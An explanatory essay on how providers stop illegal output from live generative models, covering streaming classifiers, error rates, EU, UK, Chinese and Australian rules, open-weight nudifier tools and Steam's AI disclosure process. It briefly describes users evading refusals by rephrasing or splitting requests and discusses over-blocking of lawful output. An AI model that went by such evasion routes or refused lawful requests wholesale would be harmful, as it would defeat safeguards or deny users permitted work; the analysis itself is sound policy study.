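# Safeguards against illegal content from real-time generative models, and the role of user reports

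## How real-time generation works and where illegal output can be stopped

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A game studio can use one in two ways. It can use the model during development to make, say, a few hundred background pictures, then review them and ship only the good ones. This content is *pre-generated*. Or it can build the model into the game, so that it writes a character's lines during play. This content is *live-generated*. Both terms come from Valve's *Content Survey*, the form that developers complete before they release a game on Steam, but they also apply to chatbots, image editors and voice assistants.

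Reviewers can check every file of pre-generated content before release, but live-generated content does not exist until a user requests it. The output depends on the request, the conversation so far and usually a random draw, so the same request can produce different outputs. Testers also cannot try every possible request. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word sequences, although most are meaningless. Testing before release covers only a sample of requests, so it can find requests that lead to illegal output but cannot establish that none exist.

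Nobody can read each answer before it goes out, either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, cites chat applications with millions of users as a case where decisions come too fast for a human in the loop. Providers must instead rely on a mixture of *safeguards*, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, stop or correct illegal output. How well these can work depends a good deal on how the output reaches the user.

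### From the model to the screen

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the request and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The beginning of an answer is therefore ready to show before the model has generated the end.

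The developer then chooses how to send the output to the user. By default, OpenAI's API finishes the whole answer before sending it, according to *Streaming API responses*, the company's guide for programmers who build on its models. The developer can instead use *streaming*, which shows the output piece by piece as the model generates it. Streaming hardly speeds up generation. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to the chipmaker's safety software, streaming shortens the wait for the first token, which is the wait users notice.

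A *classifier* is a separate model that scores how likely an input or output is to be prohibited. It can judge an answer once it is complete (*full detection*) or while it is still being generated (*partial detection*). Partial detection has less text to go on. For example, an answer that begins "To kill the child" is routine advice about computers if the next words are "process, send it a termination signal". OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. The moderation scores it offers alongside an answer arrive only after the full text, so if an application streams answers and relies on these scores, the user may already have read a bad answer before it is flagged.

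Checking output in chunks is a compromise between delay and accuracy. NVIDIA's software can collect 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and check them together with a short stretch of the preceding text. Larger chunks give the classifier more context. Chunks of 128 tokens shorten the delay, but the classifier may miss a violation that spans two of them. In one setting, the software sends tokens to the user before checking them, and NVIDIA acknowledges that objectionable text may reach the user before it is flagged. The application then has to handle that text, for instance by deleting the message.

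Images are easier in this respect. A typical image generator starts from random noise and cleans it up over a series of steps, and only the last steps give a picture worth showing. The software can therefore check the finished picture while the user is still waiting for it. OpenAI does this, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

Video can work the same way. A model that generates all the frames of a clip together cannot show any of them until it finishes, as *Causal Forcing* (2026) points out. Interactive video has to appear sooner, so its models generate one short segment, or chunk, at a time. *Adaptive Resource Management and Quality Control for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) treats this method as the foundation of real-time video. In *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), a system for video worlds that users can explore, each chunk starts as noise, which the model removes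 in a few steps guided by the user's text and camera movements. The chunk then feeds into the next one. A user can therefore steer a lawful scene into unlawful content from one chunk to the next.

Safeguards have little time to check real-time output. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reached 16 frames a second at 720p, with 1.2 seconds between a user's action and the first frame in response. At that rate, a safeguard that checks every frame in turn has about 60 milliseconds for each before it falls behind. The system also ran on a single desktop graphics card, and when a model runs on a user's own machine, its output reaches the screen without passing through a company's server.

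Speech also arrives in short pieces, which OpenAI's *Streaming events*, a reference page for programmers, describes as partial updates. Once the user has heard a sentence, an application cannot remove it as it could remove text from a screen, though even text may be removed too late.

### Illegal, harmful and policy-breaking output

Discussions of safeguards often use "harmful", "unsafe" and "illegal" interchangeably, which makes it hard to know what a test measured. Output is *illegal* if a particular law prohibits it. It is *harmful* if someone, such as a researcher, judges that it could hurt people. It is *policy-breaking* if it violates the rules of the company that runs the service.

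Much of the research is about harm rather than illegality. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies and sorted harmful content into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, a good deal of which is lawful in most places. Company rules also go further than the law. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits promoting unhealthy dieting to minors, which is rarely a crime, alongside material that is criminal almost everywhere. In the UK, services may take down more than is illegal as long as their terms make this clear, according to the *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation* from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Because company rules cover lawful content too, when OpenAI publishes the share of policy-violating pictures that got past its safeguards, the figure doesn't show how many illegal ones did.

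Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case of illegal content. OpenAI notes that creating or possessing it is illegal in the United States. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, covers CSAM that is wholly or partly synthetic. Consent never makes CSAM lawful, but context still matters somewhat, since the regulation makes allowance for authorities who need such material to investigate crime.

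*Non-consensual intimate material*, meaning realistic sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person made without that person's consent, is much harder for a filter to detect because a lawful picture and an unlawful one can be identical. The EU prohibition does not apply if the person gave explicit consent, if the picture shows no identifiable person, or if the depiction is cartoonish. Whether it covers an edit depends on what the earlier picture showed. It covers edits that expose more of the body, but not the brightening of an existing intimate photograph. A classifier that receives only the finished image cannot tell which kind of edit was made. According to Ofcom, sharing an intimate image without consent is illegal in the UK even if AI generated it, and creating or requesting one without consent has also been illegal since 6 February 2026.

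Whether it is illegal for a chatbot to encourage suicide can depend on the country. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) mentions reported cases in which chatbots encouraged people to take their own lives. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales under the Suicide Act 1961, but the offence requires someone who intends to encourage it, and it is not obvious how that applies to a model's output. Germany has no general offence of encouraging a freely chosen suicide, though such output is harmful there too.

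For a service with users in many places, "illegal" therefore has to mean illegal in a particular jurisdiction. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, argues that this definition does not settle which country's law a service should apply. UK law explicitly addresses uncertainty. Under *PART 11 Supplementary and general* of the Online Safety Act, the services it covers judge content on the information reasonably available to them, and the test is whether they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is illegal. A classifier produces a score, so someone still has to decide which score amounts to reasonable grounds.

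### The points of intervention

The preamble to the EU regulation lists measures that a provider might take, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and *notice and action*. Under notice and action, anyone can report illegal content to a service, which must then assess the report and respond. The earliest measures take effect before anyone uses the model. OpenAI removes CSAM from its training data so that its models do not learn to produce it. Bengio and colleagues consider such filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, though it is expensive and error-prone on large datasets and seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but users sometimes get around the refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

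The next place to stop illegal output is the user's request. OpenAI's image tool checks the text and any uploaded images before it generates anything, so a blocked request produces no image. Uploads can also be checked by *hash matching*, which OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends to developers. Software computes a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. This is of little use against new output, because a newly generated image isn't yet among the known ones. A request that looks innocent can also lead to illegal output, which checking the request alone won't catch.

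A safeguard can also act on the output, by holding back a finished picture or interrupting streamed text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, describes classifiers on Anthropic's servers that can stop a response mid-stream and notify the application. Little is publicly known about how sensitive such classifiers are. Google keeps its thresholds proprietary. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the application's developer writes the rules, so two products that use the same model may have quite different protection.

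A provider can use an account's history to distinguish someone who tries forty variants of a prohibited request from someone who set off a filter once, and it can slow down, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI bans users who attempt to generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. If illegal output gets past all these safeguards, the provider can only respond afterwards, often because a user reported it. Deleting the output achieves little, because a live model may produce it again from the same request, so the provider has to change the filter or the model.

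Bengio and colleagues think that preventing some harms may take several layers of safeguards together. If a check on the request misses 10% of illegal cases, a check on the output also misses 10%, and the misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 1%. They miss more when a user searches for wording that defeats both checks, because the misses are then related.

### Error rates when illegal output is rare

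*Recall* is the share of prohibited items that a safeguard catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are prohibited. All three depend on a decision about which items are prohibited. In the evaluation for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, an automated grader made that decision by a consensus of ten judgements, and recall was the share of policy-violating images that the prompt check or the image check caught.

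Now take a hypothetical service that produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is illegal. Its classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. A day then looks like this:

| Hypothetical day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 10,100 flags, 99 are right. Precision is about 1%.

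Precision is low because illegal output is rare. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of outputs that are illegal, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On a test set in which half the items are illegal, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to precision on a service's own traffic. For half of the flags on the hypothetical service to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of its current level.

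Whether it is acceptable for only 1% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. Automatically blocking the single output may be defensible, because one lawful output in a thousand is lost and the user can try again. But some users will be wrongly blocked more often than others. A nurse asking about injuries, or a survivor writing about abuse, may be blocked repeatedly. Banning an account or calling the police because of one flag would be a mistake 99 times in 100.

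People could review every flag at this scale, but the work would be unpleasant. At 30 seconds per flag, it would take 84 hours a day, more than ten full shifts, and reviewers would see about a hundred lawful outputs, some of them private, for each illegal one. Human review is also too slow to protect the user who is watching. OpenAI therefore suggests human review for high-confidence or high-severity signals.

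A second automatic check can shorten the queue before it reaches reviewers. Safety models that reason through a written policy could do this. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that can be slow and need a lot of computing power, which matters less for 10,000 items than for 10 million. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it. Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the illegal items and only 1% of the lawful ones. Reviewers then receive about 94 illegal items and 100 lawful ones, which is a much more manageable workload. This assumes that the second check doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

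The gain comes with five more misses, in addition to the one that the first classifier let through. That first miss never entered the queue, so no reviewer will see it and the service's count of what it caught won't include it. Unless the user reports it or the account attracts attention for some other reason, the service may never learn that it happened.

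## What the law requires providers to show

No safeguard catches every illegal output, so lawmakers who require safeguards have to decide how effective they must be and who has to prove it. The EU asks for safeguards that are "reasonable and adequate". The UK relies on risk assessments, China sets numerical pass marks, and Australia uses enforceable codes and standards. Evidence that satisfies one of these regimes could be of little use under another.

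### The EU's two cases

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate material (Article 5(1)(ba)) or CSAM (Article 5(1)(bb)). Regulation 2026/1744 added both prohibitions, which apply to *providers*, who place an AI system on the market, and *deployers*, who use one under their own authority. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from the international reporting hotline network INHOPE, notes that a provider based outside the EU is covered if it places its system on the EU market.

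Neither point bans image generators as such, and under the regulation, providers may develop the technical capability to make such material. A provider breaks the law in two cases.

In the first case, the system's purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it, including in advertising, so the provider's home page may be evidence of that purpose. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites, which advertise that they can remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos. Many also offer a menu of sex acts for turning the photo into a video. Nine of the ten were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect.

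These sites can argue that they are for consensual pictures only. But under the preamble to the regulation, the safeguards for a system intended for intimate material should include a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The sites' main safeguard, as far as Mantzarlis could tell, was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. It is hard to see how an uploader's claim could demonstrate the consent of someone who may never have heard of the site.

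Proving this from outside is difficult. Mantzarlis didn't want to use a real person's photo without consent, so he tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the law protects identifiable people, and the person in the image did not exist, so the results were probably lawful. The test also can't establish whether the sites would have treated a photo of a real stranger the same way. Mantzarlis therefore argues that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process uploads or a legal safe harbour for tests with real images donated for the purpose.

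The second case covers systems made for something else. It has two parts, and a provider breaks the law only if both are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

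This is the case that matters for ordinary chatbots and image tools. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German explainer, notes that Grok, a general chatbot rather than a small nudifier site, drew the most public attention to the problem. Koever adds that if a general tool breaks the rule, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited material.

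The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider from liability for a single freak result, but the regulation doesn't specify how often a result has to recur. Suppose a request produces a prohibited image once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times will almost certainly not see one, but a user has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. Whether the result counts as reproducible therefore depends on how many attempts the law assumes, and software can make a great many.

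The rule for deployers is narrower and covers only those who use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Accidental output doesn't break it, and neither does using a badly protected tool to make lawful pictures. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo would therefore be liable under criminal law, if at all, while the provider may be liable under the AI Act for the same picture.

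### What counts as adequate

A provider could adopt every measure on the preamble's list, from data cleaning to notice and action, and its service could still produce prohibited output. The preamble therefore treats measures as adequate only if they are reasonable for the particular system, keep pace with the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output.

The first half of the test compares a provider with its peers, and the second concerns its results. A provider that installs the best available filter but sets its threshold too high would satisfy the first half but might fail the second. It is less clear whether a provider with excellent results but old-fashioned methods would pass. The text says that measures meeting both conditions are adequate, but it doesn't say that all others are inadequate.

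The preamble and the article are also in some tension. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas under the preamble it can be enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. Suppose 1,000 test requests produce 400 prohibited images without safeguards and four with them. That 99% reduction sounds sufficient, but a user who keeps trying would still get a prohibited image about once in 250 attempts, which doesn't sound like reliable prevention. Courts use the preamble of an EU law to interpret its articles, but the preamble can't override them, so a provider that relies on the preamble's weaker wording takes a risk.

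"Demonstrably" implies that the provider needs evidence, and showing a low failure rate takes many tests. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and the safeguards never fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The result holds only for requests like those in the test. For CSAM, the tests themselves raise legal problems, and the regulation allows for red-teaming only where a defence under national law applies.

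Requests like those in the test may not be enough, because the provider must also account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical modification. Rephrasing a request is clearly one such way. Koever mentions that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, and that users can get around these blocks too. Recall measured on plainly worded requests is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are adequate, and a provider would need results from people trying to defeat the filter.

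The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the two bans apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. According to its press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, they complement its earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The earlier guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively. If the new guidelines have the same status, providers can learn from them how the Commission is likely to interpret "adequate", but a court could interpret it differently.

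### The duty to correct misuse

A provider also needs safeguards that correct misuse, although INHOPE's summary mentions only those that prevent it. Correction matters most for live-generated content. Because the article is about misuse of the system, taking down the reported image would hardly be enough if the same request still worked the next day.

A provider would want to be able to show when a report arrived, what its staff found, what they changed in the filter or the model, and whether the original request and some obvious variants still worked afterwards. The regulation sets no deadline for these steps, whereas the US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image.

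The duty applies to misuse that is "observed or reported", which gives providers an incentive to monitor less, because closer monitoring reveals more misuse that they must correct. The preamble pushes against this by naming abuse detection among the possible safeguards. It also suggests that providers that keep control of their systems, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report cases of misuse. This follow-up is optional, however, and must comply fully with privacy and data protection law, which limits how far a provider can read its users' conversations. A count of corrected cases therefore means little without some account of how closely the provider monitored its service.

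### Who checks, and what failure costs

Article 5 doesn't require providers to file evidence before release. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, have to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, although the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest. For the new prohibitions, proof becomes an issue when someone investigates. An authority would normally have to establish the infringement before imposing a fine, but a provider with no records of its own would struggle to contest the findings.

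National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. According to Koever, it received more than 40 new posts for this work. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, and for systems embedded in very large online platforms. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. For the large platforms, it starts with the risk assessments and audits they already produce under the Digital Services Act. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office is responsible for, the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

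According to the European Commission, individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. But they will usually have only screenshots, while the provider has the request logs, the classifier scores and the record of what it changed. Mantzarlis ran into the same problem with the nudifier sites.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million, and a small company with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000. The lower limit is sensible for a start-up that configured its filter badly, but it may not deter a small business built entirely on generating nude images of strangers. The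 regulation also leaves room for criminal prosecution of such a business. The criminal law on CSAM may become stricter. INHOPE reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on revised rules that address AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM, but they have yet to adopt the rules formally.

### Models that users can download

The second provider case fits a company that runs its model on its own servers. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company that released it can't see the requests, filter the output or correct a copy on someone else's computer.

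This is a large part of the problem in practice. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group of tools. A plain request involves no technical modification, so these tools may fall under the second case. Their provider is harder to identify, since one person may have trained the model, another may have built the tool around it, and Hugging Face hosts the result.

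The regulation makes two concessions to open releases. It excludes outcomes that require significant technical modification, and corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system. Koever reads the rules as making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a new system. That reading is plausible, but Article 5 doesn't state it explicitly, and it doesn't define "significant". Users of open image models often load small add-on files that change what a model can draw, and this may take a few minutes and no programming. A regulator could consider this modification significant because it changes the model, or insignificant because anybody can do it.

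Critics disagree about how strict the law should be. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned during the negotiations against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. In Koever's summary, it feared that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's biography or portrait. They also want regulators to measure success by prevention rather than takedowns. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated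 images actively hosted on the sites, and another 22 appeared on gateway pages.

Their last point is attractive but hard to put into practice. A regulator can count takedowns, but to measure prevention it would have to estimate how many images people would have made without the safeguards. The number of blocked requests gives some idea of this for a hosted service, but there is no such number for a downloaded model.

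### The UK: risk assessment

The UK's Online Safety Act requires providers to show their reasoning more than their results. A service within its scope must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to reduce that risk, and keep a written record. Ofcom publishes codes of practice with recommended measures, and a provider that follows them counts as complying with the corresponding duties. This gives providers more certainty than the EU's "adequate" standard. But a provider can follow every recommendation and still produce illegal output, and the Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable failure rate.

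The Act's scope also has a gap, because it was written around services that let users share content or search the internet. It covers chatbots that do either, but may not cover a standalone chatbot that writes its own answers without searching the live internet or letting users share them. Two chatbots with similar risks can therefore have different protections, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (8 December 2026). Ofcom opened an investigation into X over images made with Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

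The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. The government is consulting until 26 January 2027 on which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027. Once a service is fully in scope, its provider will have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal output, and Ofcom will be able to fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

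A risk assessment may be harder to check for a chatbot than for a social network. On a social network, journalists and researchers can often find illegal posts that the company missed. Chatbot conversations are private, one-to-one and often hours long, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport concedes that this makes harm harder for regulators to find. If a provider rates the risk that its chatbot will encourage suicide as low, outsiders may have few ways to test that rating other than talking to the chatbot.

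### China: test scores

China is the clearest example of a numerical standard. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, set out what the assessment should contain, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and sets these minimums for testing a model's answers:

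| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The last row is the most interesting for the European debate because a model that refuses everything would do very well on the second test but fail the third. The questions in the third bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religion, which a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely.

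The scores are still a poor measure of illegal output as the EU rules define it. The 31 risks include subversion of state power and obscenity, but also discrimination, commercial misconduct and inaccurate answers. A model could pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the overall score wouldn't show whether these were factual errors or more serious failures. That result also wouldn't mean that 10% of a service's normal answers are unacceptable, because the test questions are chosen to provoke bad answers.

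A model that falls short of a fixed pass mark can still pass by luck. If a model refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, and the minimum is 95%, it would pass about one time in ten with a sample of 300. If the provider could draw three separate samples and submit the best result, it would pass more than one time in four. Providers can also write the questions and run the assessment themselves, and developers can tune a model to a question bank they know. The document recommends updating the bank every month, which helps, although the same people may write the new questions.

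### Australia: enforceable codes and standards

In Australia, industry bodies draft codes for their own sector. If the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, finds a draft inadequate, she can write a binding standard instead. She did this for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many websites and apps. The standard has applied since December 2024 and has specific rules for generative AI services that carry a significant risk of producing the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror content.

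Providers of these services have to review and test their models for that risk and adjust them based on what they find. The Commissioner can require a report on how they have complied, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Like the EU, Australia sets no numerical pass mark. But the Australian standard is more explicit that testing is a continuing duty, so testing a model once before release would not be enough.

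The standard also has a separate category for platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face. These platforms have their own duties, including enforcing terms of use against the prohibited material. This partly addresses the open-weight problem, since a host can remove a model from its site, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Further Australian codes, in force since March 2026, require some chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. Much of that material is lawful for adults, so compliance with the codes is evidence about harm to children but doesn't show that a service prevents illegal output.

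### The dispute over "adequate"

The main objection to the EU's approach is that it sets no minimum standard for "adequate" safeguards, so a provider can't know before an investigation whether its own are good enough. The provider has to compare them with the state of the art, which is partly secret because companies such as Google don't publish the thresholds of their filters. A small provider may have to guess if it can't hire lawyers and run 300,000 tests as a large company can.

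This kind of uncertainty also encourages over-blocking. The hypothetical service produces 10 million outputs a day, and its filter misses one illegal output and blocks about 10,000 lawful ones. A stricter filter might miss one every ten days and block 200,000 lawful ones a day. Under Article 5, the provider can be fined for what it misses but not for what it wrongly blocks, so the stricter filter is safer for the provider. The regulation says it doesn't affect virtual try-on tools, medical simulations or nude art that shows no identifiable person, but nothing in the new provisions stops a provider from blocking them.

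In recital 14 of the regulation, the legislators accept that the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but consider the interference justified and "closely tailored". They note that the ban on intimate material has limits, such as the exception for consent, and that providers of systems not intended for such material need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

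This is a good reply to the charge that the ban prohibits too much. It is less convincing about over-blocking, because a narrow definition helps only if a filter can apply it. A filter can't detect consent from a picture, so the easy solution is to block every realistic nude. A regulator could interpret the word "reasonable" to exclude a filter that blocks 200,000 lawful outputs to stop one more illegal one, and could ask for false positive rates along with recall. The regulation doesn't require this, but it would be an improvement, and the Chinese test shows that a limit on wrongful refusals is feasible.

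One argument against a pass mark is that any number chosen in 2026 would reflect the filters of 2026, leaving providers little legal reason to do better. A pass mark would also need an official set of test requests, which developers would then train against. The "state of the art" standard rises as filters improve, without a new law. I therefore think the stronger objection is that the law doesn't require comparable evidence. The EU could keep its flexible standard and still specify which figures providers have to record, so that investigators could compare services.

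In a similar dispute in the United States, xAI, the developer of Grok, has challenged Minnesota's law against nudification technology in court on free-speech grounds. American courts are generally stricter than European ones about laws that restrict expression because of its content. Such a law usually has to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on virtual child pornography, partly because the ban covered images made without any real child. It left alone a separate provision on altered pictures of real children, whose interests are directly at stake. Nudified photos of identifiable people are closer to those altered pictures, which helps a state defending such a law. The state may still have to explain how much lawful expression its rule would suppress, and whether a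 narrower rule would protect people equally well.

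## What Steam and other stores ask of developers

Developers who build a generative model into a game or app usually have to satisfy an app store before any regulator examines their product. Steam, Valve's store for PC games, relies largely on developers to describe their own safeguards. These self-declarations are easy to collect, but the developers who write them have an interest in getting the game on sale.

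### How Valve's policy developed

In 2023, Valve refused some games with AI-generated art because the developers couldn't show that they had the rights to it. Image models learn from huge numbers of pictures, many of them copyrighted, and nobody knew how courts would treat the results. Valve later said it had needed time to learn about this "fast-moving and legally murky space", according to The FPS Review.

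In January 2024, Valve announced new rules that would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use AI, according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. Developers now had to disclose their use of AI in the Content Survey, and players could report illegal live-generated content from inside a game.

The rules for pre-generated content still reflect the copyright dispute. Developers promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing, and Valve reviews AI content the same way it reviews everything else. The same rules apply to live-generated content, but developers must also describe the "guardrails" that stop the model from generating illegal content.

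Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026, and most of the press coverage was about development tools. According to VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, the new wording makes clear that developers needn't disclose tools such as code helpers. A separate question covers live-generated content: "Do you use AI to live-generate content or code during gameplay?" (GAMINGbible, 2026). According to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, developers must have safeguards that keep "inappropriate and illegal content" from reaching players, or Valve will pull the game from the store.

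On paper, the warning is stricter than the published survey instructions, which only ask developers to describe their safeguards. It makes developers responsible for whether those safeguards work. No safeguard stops everything, so if Valve applied the warning literally, it would eventually have to remove any popular game with a chatbot. The warning also covers "inappropriate" content, much of which is lawful, so a game's removal wouldn't by itself show that the game had produced anything illegal.

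### From the survey to the overlay button

Developers complete the survey before they submit the store page and the *build*, the version of the game that players will download. Valve's staff then compare the answers with both. This can work well for pre-generated content, because a reviewer can look at the pictures and listen to the voices. With live-generated content, a reviewer can confirm that a chatbot exists, and perhaps that it refuses an obvious request, but is unlikely to see a rare failure. Suppose a character produces something illegal once in 500 exchanges. A reviewer who tries 50 exchanges has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 players then have 100 exchanges each, they will see about 2,000 illegal outputs in total.

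Reviewers are also short of time. Steam released 5,253 games in November 2026, and 2,790 of them, or more than 90 a day, disclosed AI, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). At the start of that month, Valve told developers that reviews were taking up to 12 business days instead of the usual three to five, largely because so many games needed a second review. It responded with a longer checklist. The new items listed in VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) cover installation, achievements, saved games and screenshots, but not AI. One requires developers to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before they submit it.

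Valve publishes part of the disclosure on the game's store page, and developers must still write a statement for it since the 2026 rewrite, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve tweak Steam AI disclosure form for developers* (2026). To edit the survey after approval, they must contact Steam Support, explain what has changed and tell a tester how to reach the new content. This makes it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed. But the model behind a game often runs on another company's servers, and a new version of the model can change what the characters say without any change to the build. The developer might not consider this updated content, or might not know about it.

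Once the game is on sale, players can report illegal live-generated content with a button in the Steam overlay, a panel that opens on top of the running game. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* remarked that readers might not have noticed the button. Valve's staff assess reports "on a regular basis" and investigate or take further steps, but the survey page gives no deadline.

According to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, a 2024 interview published by the Swedish Intellectual Property Office (PRV), developers themselves must let players flag illegal or harmful content and must then remove it. Valve's survey instructions mention only reports to Valve. If PRV is right, a Steam game needs two report channels, one to Valve and one to the developer, and a developer who read only the survey page would miss the second.

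### Why Valve excludes live-generated sexual content

Valve won't ship games with live-generated adult-only sexual content, whatever safeguards the developer describes. It says it wants to enforce legal limits on sexual content while respecting developers' creative freedom and meeting customers' expectations. It thinks live generation could interfere with these goals, and considers the legal and customer risks too great "at this time".

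Its treatment of pre-generated sexual content helps explain why. Developers must disclose all the adult content in a build, even material that players can't reach, so reviewers have a finite set of files to check. They can't check in advance every sexual image that a model might draw on request. A small change to the request can turn a lawful picture of a fictional adult into CSAM, or into a picture of a real person who never consented. Most games can reduce this risk by blocking all sexual content, but a game that sells sexual content would have to rely on a filter that often can't tell lawful pictures from unlawful ones.

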